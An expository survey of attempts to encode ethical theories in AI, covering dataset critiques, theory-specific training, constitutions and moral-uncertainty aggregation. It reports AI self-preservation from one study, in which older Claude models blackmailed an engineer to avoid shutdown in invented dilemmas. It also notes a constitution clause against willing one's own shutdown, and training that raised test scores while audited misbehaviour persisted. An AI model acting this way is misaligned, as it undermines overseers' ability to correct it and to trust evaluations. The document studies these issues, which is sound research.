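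The wording of the task can explain at least some low scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs built from ETHICS. Five well-regarded models picked the right answer 86% to 94% of the time for deontology but only 42% to 56% of the time for utilitarianism. The utilitarianism prompt asked whether a situation was pleasant, and the models scored each scene as a reply to that question. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard test set rose to between 69% and 79%. A designer who used such a model in training as "the utilitarian reward" could get near-random behaviour because of a badly worded prompt.

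*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the effect of pushing a model's internal activations along a direction labelled consequentialist. The model's accuracy on the utilitarianism pairs rose from 70.1% to 70.7% at best, then declined with harder pushes. Accuracy should have risen more if the pairs test utilitarian judgment, but this adds only weak evidence that they don't, since the direction may not have captured consequentialism well.

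The deontological labels fit their name better. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), who built the Japanese dataset *JETHICS* on the same plan, point out that role duties are agent-relative, because a parent's duty to protect a child depends on being that child's parent. The excuses also fit Ross's prima facie duties. But neither task contains a constraint against harming some people to save more. Nobody asked workers, for example, whether a teacher may let one student cheat to stop two colleagues from letting their own students cheat. A model could therefore score 100% on both tasks while treating every duty as a goal of minimising total violations.

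The virtue labels record whether a word describes a scene. Many of the words, such as "shy", "mad" and "tough", aren't virtues or vices. Without learning what an honest machine would do when the truth might hurt Ana, a classifier could learn that "dishonest" describes a machine that lies to her. It also couldn't learn anything about lasting dispositions, because each character appears in only a sentence or two.

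### What filtering removes

Takeshita and Rzepka measured agreement among their labellers using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for role duties, 0.61 for excuses, 0.59 for virtue and only 0.18 for utilitarianism. They suggest that the utilitarianism figure was low because labellers relied on their own ideas of well-being, which differ considerably. They argue that this doesn't compromise the dataset, because they excluded examples with significant disagreement.

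Excluding disputed examples helps less than it seems to, at least with the thresholds that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS. Deontology examples needed agreement from four of five workers, virtue examples from all three, and utilitarian rankings from a majority of seven. If each worker were equally likely to give either answer, an example would still be kept with its original label 19% of the time in deontology, 13% in virtue and 50% for a pair of utilitarian scenes. The most lenient filter thus applies to the utilitarian category, which had the lowest agreement, in Japan at any rate.

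A stricter filter would remove even more of the examples on which ethical theories disagree, and those examples are needed to show which theory a classifier has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, not dilemmas, and told workers to avoid controversy, but the theories usually agree on clear-cut examples. Suppose 60% of workers would condemn the clinic's lie because it is a lie, and the rest would approve because more people recover. At least four of five workers will condemn it only 34% of the time, and at least four of five will approve only 9% of the time. The case is therefore usually discarded, and if it survives, its label records which view happened to dominate among five people, not what utilitarianism or deontology implies.

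ETHICS includes about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were nearly evenly split. They test whether a model can recognise controversy, which the 2020 models did poorly, but they are not labelled with what each theory would conclude.

### The defence, and the missing ground truth

Hendrycks and colleagues present the dataset as a way to "measure, but not load" ethical knowledge. They consider it large enough to test what a model has already learned about morality, but too small to teach morality soundly. On this view, any utilitarian or deontologist needs the concepts of pleasantness and reasonable excuses, and a model that lacks them cannot apply either theory.

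That answers most of the objections above, as long as people use ETHICS only in this way. But the paper also describes the learned score as a utility function that could be used in optimisation, and suggests that models' ethical knowledge might one day steer chatbots or help reinforcement learning agents choose good actions. Other researchers have since trained a classifier on each theory's labels and combined the outputs, which assumes that each classifier represents its theory.

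In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that no benchmark can measure whether a machine is ethical. A benchmark compares answers with a ground truth, so its makers must assume that there are moral facts and that they know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and so can't be true or false, and others hold that all such claims are false. Data about what people approve of can't provide that ground truth, because even if most people say they would do something, it doesn't follow that a machine ought to do it. Even if there were moral facts, machines would keep encountering rare situations that no test covered. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer that researchers talk about values, which forces them to say whose values they mean.

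LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is strongest against anyone who reads a high ETHICS score as a sign that a model is moral. It has less force against the more modest test of whether a classifier gives a particular theory's verdicts. Someone who thinks all moral claims are false can still agree that classic utilitarianism recommends whatever produces the greatest total welfare. LaCroix and Luccioni object that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, but they also explain that some utilitarians would push a man off a footbridge to save five people and that a Kantian would forbid it. Those are right answers relative to a theory. This defence doesn't work for ETHICS as it stands, because its workers judged what was pleasant or reasonable, not what a theory implied.

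### What a better dataset would need

Labels for a theory have to come from people who know it. These experts would say what the theory requires, whether or not they accept it, and researchers could then report how well experts on the same theory agree. The criteria that moral philosophers wrote for MoReBench are a step in this direction, although they are used to score a model's reasoning instead of to label cases. Labels written by a language model would be cheaper, but someone would still have to check them against an expert's.

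Better criteria aren't enough, because the cases also need to be ones on which the theories disagree. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores answers on 14 criteria grouped by theory, such as universalisability for deontology, long-term utility for utilitarianism and practical wisdom for virtue. These criteria are much closer to the theories than the ETHICS labels are. But GPT-5 outscored people on all 14, averaging 93 out of 100 for deontology, 85 for utilitarianism and 89 for virtue. Answers that score well on every theory may well be good ones, but they don't show which theory a machine would follow when the theories conflict.

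The clinic would be a usable test case, since total felt welfare favours LIE, a duty to keep promises favours KEEP, and SPLIT produces the smallest complaint. Changing one fact at a time would make the test more informative. If Ben and Carla gain less from the lie, the utilitarian label should change and the absolutist's should not. If nobody promised Ana the drug, any label that rested on the promise should change and the utilitarian label should not. A classifier that has only learned what people tend to approve of would have trouble following both sets of changes.

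Experts would still need to know which version of a theory to apply. For example, a hedonist and a desire theorist can both be utilitarians but rank LIE differently. If the dataset had a single "utilitarianism" column, they would disagree, and the usual filter would discard the case.

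## Training language models to act on a given theory

To make a language model act on a theory, developers have to change how the model itself responds, because a classifier that labels LIE as dishonest doesn't stop a machine from lying. Some have rewarded models for choices that fit a theory, and others have trained models to imitate answers written to follow one.

### Two rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

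In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the iterated version, they play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves.

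Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used the iterated game to train Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google. They wrote the rewards by hand instead of learning them from people's ratings. For each round, the two moral rewards were:

- **Utilitarian:** the model's payoff plus its opponent's payoff.
- **Deontological:** −3 if the model defects after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

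Training with these rewards made the model more cooperative, and it could also undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier.

The deontological reward is agent-relative, because only the model's own defections count against it. It covers a single duty, which is roughly not to betray someone who has just been helpful. Even for that duty, it produces some strange rankings, such as scoring constant defection above occasional defection. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. A model that defects in every round is penalized only once, in the second round, because the opponent cooperates only in the first. A model that defects in every third round is penalized each time and loses 99 points over 99 rounds. Constant cooperation still scores best, with no penalty.

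With the payoffs above, the utilitarian reward is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so the training could not distinguish "maximise the total" from "always cooperate". Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games. Some of what the models had learned carried over, but the utilitarian model failed in a game where defecting would have raised the total. It had probably learned something closer to a habit of cooperating than to utilitarianism.

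*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o by imitation instead. A formula determines the best moves in a version of the game where one player moves first, and the model learns from those moves as examples. One formula is selfish. The other follows *homo moralis*, an economists' model of a person who gives some weight, κ, to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. In a single round with the payoffs above, if the opponent cooperates with probability p, the two moves are worth:

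- cooperate: (1 − κ) × 3p + 3κ
- defect: (1 − κ) × (3p + 1) + κ

Cooperating is worth more when κ is above one third, whatever p is. A Kantian would recognise the question "What if everyone did the same?", but wouldn't accept a weight that lets self-interest override the answer.

### Rewarding a choice and its vocabulary

The games that Tennant and colleagues used for testing resemble the one they used for training, which makes it hard to tell how far the models generalised. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, raise this objection and use written dilemmas instead. They took 680 two-option cases on which human judges had disagreed, then prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reason through each as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an option each time. In one case, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill the soldier, and the other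 two are to refuse. A utilitarian could dispute the first label, because killing wounded soldiers might make every later war worse.

The three labels agree in 509 of the 680 cases, or about 75%. For example, all three favour shooting an armed abuser who is threatening to kill a victim. An and Du trained and tested only on the other 171 cases, which is sensible because cases where all three labels agree can't show which theory a model has learned. But each case has only two options, so two of the three theories still agree in each of the 171. A model trained on the deontological labels therefore gets much of its reward for choices that a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist would also make.

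They trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for each theory. Each version earned 3 points for choosing the option labelled with its target theory, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list for the theory, up to a maximum of 2. With this cap, a wrong choice scores at most 1 and a right choice at least 3, so using listed words can't make up for a wrong choice. However, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the reasoning makes sense, so seven listed words scattered through an irrelevant argument earn the same bonus as they would in a sound deontological one.

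An and Du used 119 of the cases for training and 50 for testing. The table shows their alignment scores on the test cases. The scores add up to 1 across the three theories.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

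The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. Training on the virtue labels never raised the virtue score above its starting point.

These scores exaggerate the changes in behaviour. If s is the share of cases in which the model's choices match a theory's labels, that theory's score is e^(s/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression for all three theories. A small τ turns modest differences into large ones. If τ is 0.1, a model that matches the utilitarian labels 70% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time scores 0.965 for utilitarianism. An and Du also report each model's best score on the test cases at any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

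An and Du suggest that training on virtue failed because the model already leaned toward virtue. That can't be the whole explanation, since a starting score of 0.586 leaves much room to improve. With τ at 0.1, that score would mean the model matched the virtue labels only about 10 percentage points more often than the others. Perhaps the virtue labels follow no pattern simple enough to learn from 119 cases, as one might expect of a theory that relies on practical wisdom.

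Fifty short dilemmas are also unlike most of what an AI agent does at work. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most of this work checks whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. An and Du's test is even narrower, because it checks whether one model matches another model's account of what each theory requires.

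### Four constitutions for one small model

A developer can also state a theory in prose and leave a language model to apply it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with four constitutions of ten articles each. Three set out consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth, called "subordinate", is based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and requires the AI to pursue goals set by humans and never to choose its own.

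The researchers used constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A large language model used one constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the rewritten answers. The smaller model started as a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful responses to 92% of the requests in a standard safety test.

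Each training set had 500 ordinary examples and 500 answers to harmful requests. In the broad version, the harmful requests were of many kinds. In the two narrow versions, they all concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on the safety test after training.

| Constitution | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
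| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Training on one kind of harm also made models less likely to produce quite different kinds. The researchers removed examples involving chemical or biological weapons from the harassment set, yet the models trained on it gave harmful responses to requests about such weapons 32% to 44% of the time, down from 98%. Models trained on illegal acts produced misinformation 13% to 29% of the time, down from 91%, although no example in their training set involved misinformation.

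The ranking of the constitutions depended on the training set. The virtue constitution was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was safest after training on harassment alone. After broad training, the virtue, deontological and consequentialist models gave harmful responses to 3% to 5% of requests for misinformation. After training only on illegal acts, the consequentialist model's rate was 24%, compared with 13% for virtue and 15% for deontology. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should compare ethical theories on cases unlike the training examples as well as on familiar ones.

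That advice seems right, but the new rankings are less certain than the overall spread. Each figure comes from one trained model, so another training run might reverse a close result. The significance tests also treat five answers to the same request as independent evidence. The fall from 92% is far too large for either problem to explain, but either might explain the 3.5-point gap between consequentialism and virtue after training on harassment.

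A model's refusal of harmful requests can't show which theory it has learned, because all four constitutions recommend refusing. When asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the larger model refused under each constitution and changed only its reasons. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the trained models whether they would make statements like "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". A believer in the theory would reject about half of the statements. The table shows how often each model gave the believer's answer.

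| Model | Utilitarian statements | Deontological statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a constitution | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad training | 82% | 13% |
| Deontological, broad training | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |

Broad deontological training made the model reject utilitarianism but did not make it endorse deontology more often. Training on harassment alone had a much stronger effect on deontological statements, for unclear reasons. Virtue ethics left little room for a measurable increase because the original model already gave the virtue ethicist's answer 93% of the time.

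Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the models acquired distinct ethical characters, not just a general disposition to be good. The opposite shifts for consequentialism and deontology rule out a single "good assistant" as the whole explanation. But the training answers were full of the theories' own language. The deontological refusal about the co-worker, for instance, includes the principle that rightness doesn't depend on whether an act has beneficial outcomes. A model that had learned to repeat such sentences would do well on the statements even if its choices hadn't changed. A test closer to the clinic case, where following a duty leaves other people worse off, would give much better evidence of distinct characters.

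The constitutions also leave open many choices that a designer would have to make to write a formula. The consequentialist one allows total welfare, average welfare, extra weight for the worse off and egalitarian measures, which don't all favour the same option in the clinic. The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever their benefits but allows exceptions in catastrophes, and it also includes Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. The larger model has to resolve these choices case by case as it rewrites the answers.

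A low rate of harmful responses doesn't show that a constitution is safe in other ways. The virtue constitution, for example, tells the AI to refuse to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation, but the safety test has no cases in which people try to shut the model down.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't follow any one theory. Much of it describes a character, with traits such as honesty and care for others, and explains the reasons behind its guidance so that Claude can use judgment in cases nobody anticipated. It also sets a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which apply no matter how strong the argument for an exception seems.

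The hard constraints work like a filter. They restrict what Claude itself does and don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things, so refusing always satisfies all of them. Claude is also supposed to respect them even if someone will later retrain it to violate them as a result, and most deontologists would presumably agree. Honesty isn't a hard constraint, although the constitution asks for a standard that comes close to one, so if Claude ran the clinic, its character and judgment would have to rule out LIE.

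*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains models on this document. The researchers worked mainly with older Claude models and measured how often they misbehaved in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers instead used answers that discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

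In an even more efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The most important step in producing the data was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

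The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly reports that teaching a model the content of its written specification improves how later alignment training generalises.

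These results favour encodings that include a theory's reasons over encodings of its verdicts alone. But the reasons were explanations written for the user, so the experiments don't show that the models act because of them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that some of what they had learned was a description of someone else. In one dilemma, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

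Training on dilemmas like those in the test also made problems harder to detect, because it improved the test results without reducing the misbehaviour that separate automated audits found. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

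Kutasov and colleagues found that a few methods generalised and several did not. They measured success on a small set of dilemmas, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss. This is a serious problem for encoding a virtue, because on Alfano's conditions a person has a virtue only if they respond to the same reasons in most contexts. If training makes Claude honest in conversation but not when managing a drug supply, Claude has acquired a local habit that resembles honesty. The hard constraints are at risk too, because Anthropic also relies partly on training to get Claude to follow them, so a rule that is absolute on paper may be only a strong tendency in the model.

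### Whether a stance survives rewording

A model that has adopted a theory should give the same verdict when someone describes the same case in different words. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four scenarios. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the language of duty, outcomes and character, without naming any theory. They gave all 36 prompts to three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

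They then used Google's Gemini models to help translate the answers into statements of modal logic, the family of logics that includes deontic logic. For each model, they checked the three answers about the same scenario in the same moral language for contradictions, two at a time.

Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. It comes from one scenario, in which a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her that he is at the shops. When the prompts used the language of duty, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the results were much less dramatic:

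| Language of the prompts | Conflicting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Outcomes | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Character | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Even these figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because the prompts changed more than the wording. In the dementia scenario, one prompt describes lying as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks whether it is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and asks whether telling the truth is correct. Because the prompts concern opposite acts and different duties, a deontologist like Ross might well emphasise a different duty in each answer.

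Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. Llama's answer to the first of these prompts made the moral correctness of the choice depend on its motives and consequences, while its answer to the second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but a person could consistently hold both views. Both answers were also sympathetic to the lie. It would be simpler to measure whether the model's final recommendation changed.

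The study suggests that small models are easily swayed by whichever consideration a prompt mentions, but it can't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 share this weakness. No one had trained these three models to follow a particular theory, so the test would be more informative on models trained to do so, such as the four constitution-trained versions of Mistral. For the deontological version, the prompts could describe the clinic's lie as "telling Ana that no drug is left" or as "letting Ana believe that no drug is left by giving her a false stock report". Both involve deliberate deception and a broken promise, so the model should reject both, even when a prompt emphasizes how much Ben and Carla would benefit.

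## How encoding choices decide the result when theories are combined

Each of those constitutions commits a model to one outlook. Many designers would rather not commit, because philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. They can instead give a machine several theories and a credence in each, the probability that the theory is correct. A clinic machine with a credence of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology then has to weigh a case for LIE against a case for telling Ana the truth.

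### Scores, spreads and ranks

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If C₁ is the credence in theory 1 and W₁(a) is the score that theory gives option a, the machine picks the option with the highest

C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

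The rule needs scores in a common unit, but the theories have no common unit. Suppose the utilitarian scores for KEEP, SPLIT and LIE are 15, 16 and 20, and the deontologist scores a lie at −k and everything else at 0. If p is the credence in utilitarianism, LIE beats SPLIT when 4p is greater than k(1 − p). Setting k to 1, 10 or 100 expresses the same prohibition, but the machine lies once p passes 0.2, 0.71 or 0.96 respectively.

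Variance normalisation removes this dependence. Before multiplying by the credences, the designer subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides by their standard deviation. This gives every theory the same spread. The utilitarian scores become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The deontologist's become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, whatever k is.

Some theories only rank options and have no scores to normalise. MacAskill and colleagues want the combining rule to respect such differences in how much information theories provide. One method, named after the Borda count used in elections, scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so three options in order score 2, 0 and −2. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this seems to give a purely ordinal theory a numerical scale. The step from first place to second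 counts as much as the step from second to third, although a ranking gives no basis for comparing the two steps.

### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested several rules on agents in small grid worlds. In each world, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can intervene in one or more ways. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand.

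| World | Options | Utilitarian scores | Deontological scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | switch track, do nothing | −1, −X | −1, 0 |
| Classic, boosted | switch track, do nothing | −1, −X | −10, 0 |
| Double | push a man, switch track, do nothing | −1, −2, −X | −4, −1, 0 |
| Doomsday | switch track, do nothing, doomsday | −1, −X, −300 | −1, 0, −10 |

In the classic world, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will hit one person. Multiplying the deontological penalty by ten leaves the theory's preferences unchanged, but it greatly changed what the agent did when it maximised expected choiceworthiness. With five people on the main track, the formula implies that the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2 with the original penalty, or above 0.71 with the larger one. Under variance normalisation, the agent behaved the same way with either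 penalty.

The designer still has to decide which options to measure the spread over. If the spread covers only the decision at hand and there are two options, normalisation turns any theory's scores into +1 and −1. The agent then follows whichever theory has more credence, whether switching saves one extra person or a million. Ecoffet and Lehman instead averaged the variance over the situations the agent met in training, where X ranged from 1 to 10, so their agent became more ready to switch as X rose. But the exchange rate then depends on the training situations. Had X ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian spread would have been about eleven times as wide, and each life on the track would have counted for about an eleventh as much.

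The doomsday world adds an option that harms a great many people. Both theories rank it last and the agent never chose it, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched. The option scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, so it widens the utilitarian spread far more and shrinks the utilitarian preference between the other two options. For a single decision with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

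Deleting options that every theory ranks last would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that doomsday would have to be restored as an option if a third theory, given a small credence, favoured it. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. It implies that a rule that doesn't use chance must follow one theory alone if it always respects unanimous preferences and adding an option that isn't chosen never changes the winner.

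Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, a rule that the doomsday option didn't affect. It gives each theory a budget of votes and trains a separate network to cast them for that theory. In the classic world, each network learned to cast all its votes for its favourite option, so the theory with more credence decided the outcome, however little it had at stake. In the double world, this agent almost never switched to the track with two people, the obvious compromise between pushing a man in front of the trolley and letting it hit X people. The agent with variance normalisation did switch when the credences were fairly close. With five people on the main track, the scores in the table favour switching at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and 0.75.

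In a variant of Nash voting, the number of theories can also affect the result. Suppose credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote of size v uses v² of that budget. Utilitarianism can then cast √0.6, or 0.77, against deontology's √0.4, or 0.63, and the agent switches. If the designer instead splits deontology into two variants, each with a credence of 0.2 and both in favour of doing nothing, the variants together cast 2√0.2, or 0.89, and the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence, so that two variants with the same preferences together have the same influence as the undivided theory.

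The scores also have to account for what the combined agent will do later. In another world, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Ecoffet and Lehman first trained each theory's scores with a standard method, which assumes that the agent will follow that theory alone in every later choice. This made the utilitarian scores for lying too high, and the agent often lied to the guard and then failed to push the man. That saves nobody and adds a lie, so it is no better than doing nothing under either theory. Training the scores on the actions the combined agent actually takes almost eliminated the problem.

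Each plot of the agent's choices comes from one training run. Where the results were unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought most representative. The mechanisms follow from the formulas, so they are better established than the exact boundaries in the plots.

### Three classifiers added together

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined trained models instead of tables. They trained one model on each of three parts of ETHICS, where crowdworkers had judged pleasantness, duties and traits without applying any theory as a whole. Each model's output then had to become a score for an action:

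- **Utilitarianism:** the model's pleasantness score, unchanged.
- **Deontology:** the probability that the action is permissible, with the action entered as if it were a duty that follows from the role "I am a human".
- **Virtue:** the model finds which of 695 character words most probably fits the action, and the score is how positive that word is according to a sentiment dictionary.

A small change in the virtue model could reverse its result for the clinic. The score for LIE is presumably negative if "deceitful" is slightly more probable than "compassionate" as a description of it, and positive if "deceitful" is slightly less probable. A designer could also have averaged over all the words or scored honesty alone.

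Takeshita and colleagues gave the three theories equal credence, which roughly matches a survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. They tested the sum on short cases from the commonsense part of ETHICS:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontology alone | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism alone | 76.5% |
| Virtue alone | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

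The improvement doesn't show that combining theories produces better moral judgment. A simple majority vote of any three classifiers with these accuracies, even ones unrelated to ethics, would be right 84.5% of the time if their errors were independent. The test also left out moral dilemmas, where combining theories is supposed to help. Takeshita and colleagues used 1,000 of the commonsense labels to set the utilitarian model's threshold between right and wrong, so its judgments were partly fitted to those labels.

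Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the combined model on pairs of actions. Its answers matched the students' judgments on 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, the network trained directly on people's moral judgments. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert, because neither gives reasons. The pairs have the same problem as the two-option trolley case. Because a representative set of actions is hard to choose, Takeshita and colleagues measured the spread of each theory's scores over only the options being compared. With two options and equal credences, the normalised sum is then a majority vote that ignores how large a difference each theory sees between the options.

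### The clinic under two theories

The clinic has three options, so the gaps between a theory's scores still matter after normalisation. The table combines the utilitarian scores of 15, 16 and 20 with four encodings of deontology. The last encoding is the agent-neutral count of lies, taken from the version of the case in which LIE prevents a colleague from telling two lies.

| Encoding of deontology | KEEP, SPLIT, LIE | Choice as utilitarian credence rises |
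|---|---|---|
| One prohibition, on lying | 0, 0, −1 | SPLIT up to 0.53, then LIE |
| Graded duties | 0, −1, −4 | KEEP up to 0.50, then LIE |
| Ranks | 2, 0, −2 | KEEP up to 0.51, then LIE |
| Everyone's lies | −2, −2, −1 | LIE at any credence |

With the single prohibition on lying, LIE scores 1.85 higher than SPLIT under utilitarianism and 2.12 lower under deontology after normalisation. If p is the credence in utilitarianism, LIE and SPLIT tie when 1.85p = 2.12(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.53. When p is 0, KEEP and SPLIT tie, because the prohibition doesn't cover promises.

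The prohibition, the graded duties and the ranks barely differ on when the machine should start lying. They differ on what it should do until then, because only the graded duties and the ranks include the promise. Counting everyone's lies has a much larger effect. It in effect gives the machine two theories that both recommend deceiving Ana, so the machine will deceive her however the designer divides credence between them.

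When duties are graded, the machine never compromises on SPLIT, even though the same deontological scores led the trolley agent to compromise in the double world, because the utilitarian scores are different. A lottery that picks LIE one time in four and KEEP otherwise has the same expected deontological score as SPLIT, −1, but an expected welfare of 16.25 instead of 16. SPLIT would have to produce more than 16.25 units of welfare before any pair of credences could favour it. Rescaling the theories can't change this, because it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between options within each theory. The designer made dividing the drug a quarter as bad as lying, but dividing it adds only 1 unit of welfare over KEEP, a fifth of the 5 that lying adds.

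The result also depends on which options the programmer lists. Suppose the machine could also pour the drug away, leaving all three patients at 3 and total welfare at 9. Utilitarianism ranks this option last, and the ban on lying gives no reason to prefer it to KEEP or SPLIT. But with the single prohibition, adding it raises the credence at which the machine starts lying from 0.53 to 0.69. Listing every physically possible action, rather than only the sensible ones, would therefore make the machine less ready to lie here, though the difference has no moral basis.

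A designer who can't choose between encodings might divide the deontologist's credence among them. If half goes to the single prohibition and half to graded duties, the machine picks KEEP up to a utilitarian credence of 0.39, SPLIT between 0.39 and 0.51, and LIE above that. So dividing a theory into variants can change the result even under variance normalisation, if the variants score the options differently.

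### Theories that resist a score

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that many respectable theories can't take the form that expected choiceworthiness requires. ("MITE" stands for "maximise intertheoretic expectation", which is the same rule.)

Hedden gives the example of a theory on which giving money to charity is admirable but optional. If giving scores higher than keeping the money, someone certain of the theory would be required to give, which the theory denies. If the two score the same, even a tiny credence in a mildly egoist theory makes keeping the money the only right choice. Equal scores also lead to a contradiction when there are two ways of giving. Sending $1,000 online is better than sending it by post, which takes longer. But the theory permits keeping the money instead of sending it either way, so both ways would have to score the same as keeping it, and therefore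 the same as each other.

Absolute prohibitions violate the continuity axiom, so no finite penalty can represent them. If the designer gives LIE a score of minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity even when credence in absolutism is one in a million, and every other theory becomes irrelevant to whether the machine may lie. Hedden mentions possible repairs, such as scores that change with context, or surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. These repairs lead to different choices in various situations, and Hedden finds it hard to see how anyone could justify picking one.

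Variance normalisation errs in the opposite direction. It converts a penalty of a million to the same values as a penalty of 1 (0.71, 0.71 and −1.41), so the machine will lie once its utilitarian credence passes 0.53. An absolutist could reasonably object that this turns an absolute ban into an ordinary preference. I think the encoding matters more than the credence here, because at a utilitarian credence of 0.9 the machine will not lie under the infinite penalty but will under the normalised one, even though both are meant to express the same prohibition.

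Scale is a problem even between theories that both maximise happiness. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Someone who is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and uses each as its theory's score, should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that the average matters. Multiplying the average by some large number would lower that threshold, but neither theory specifies the number.

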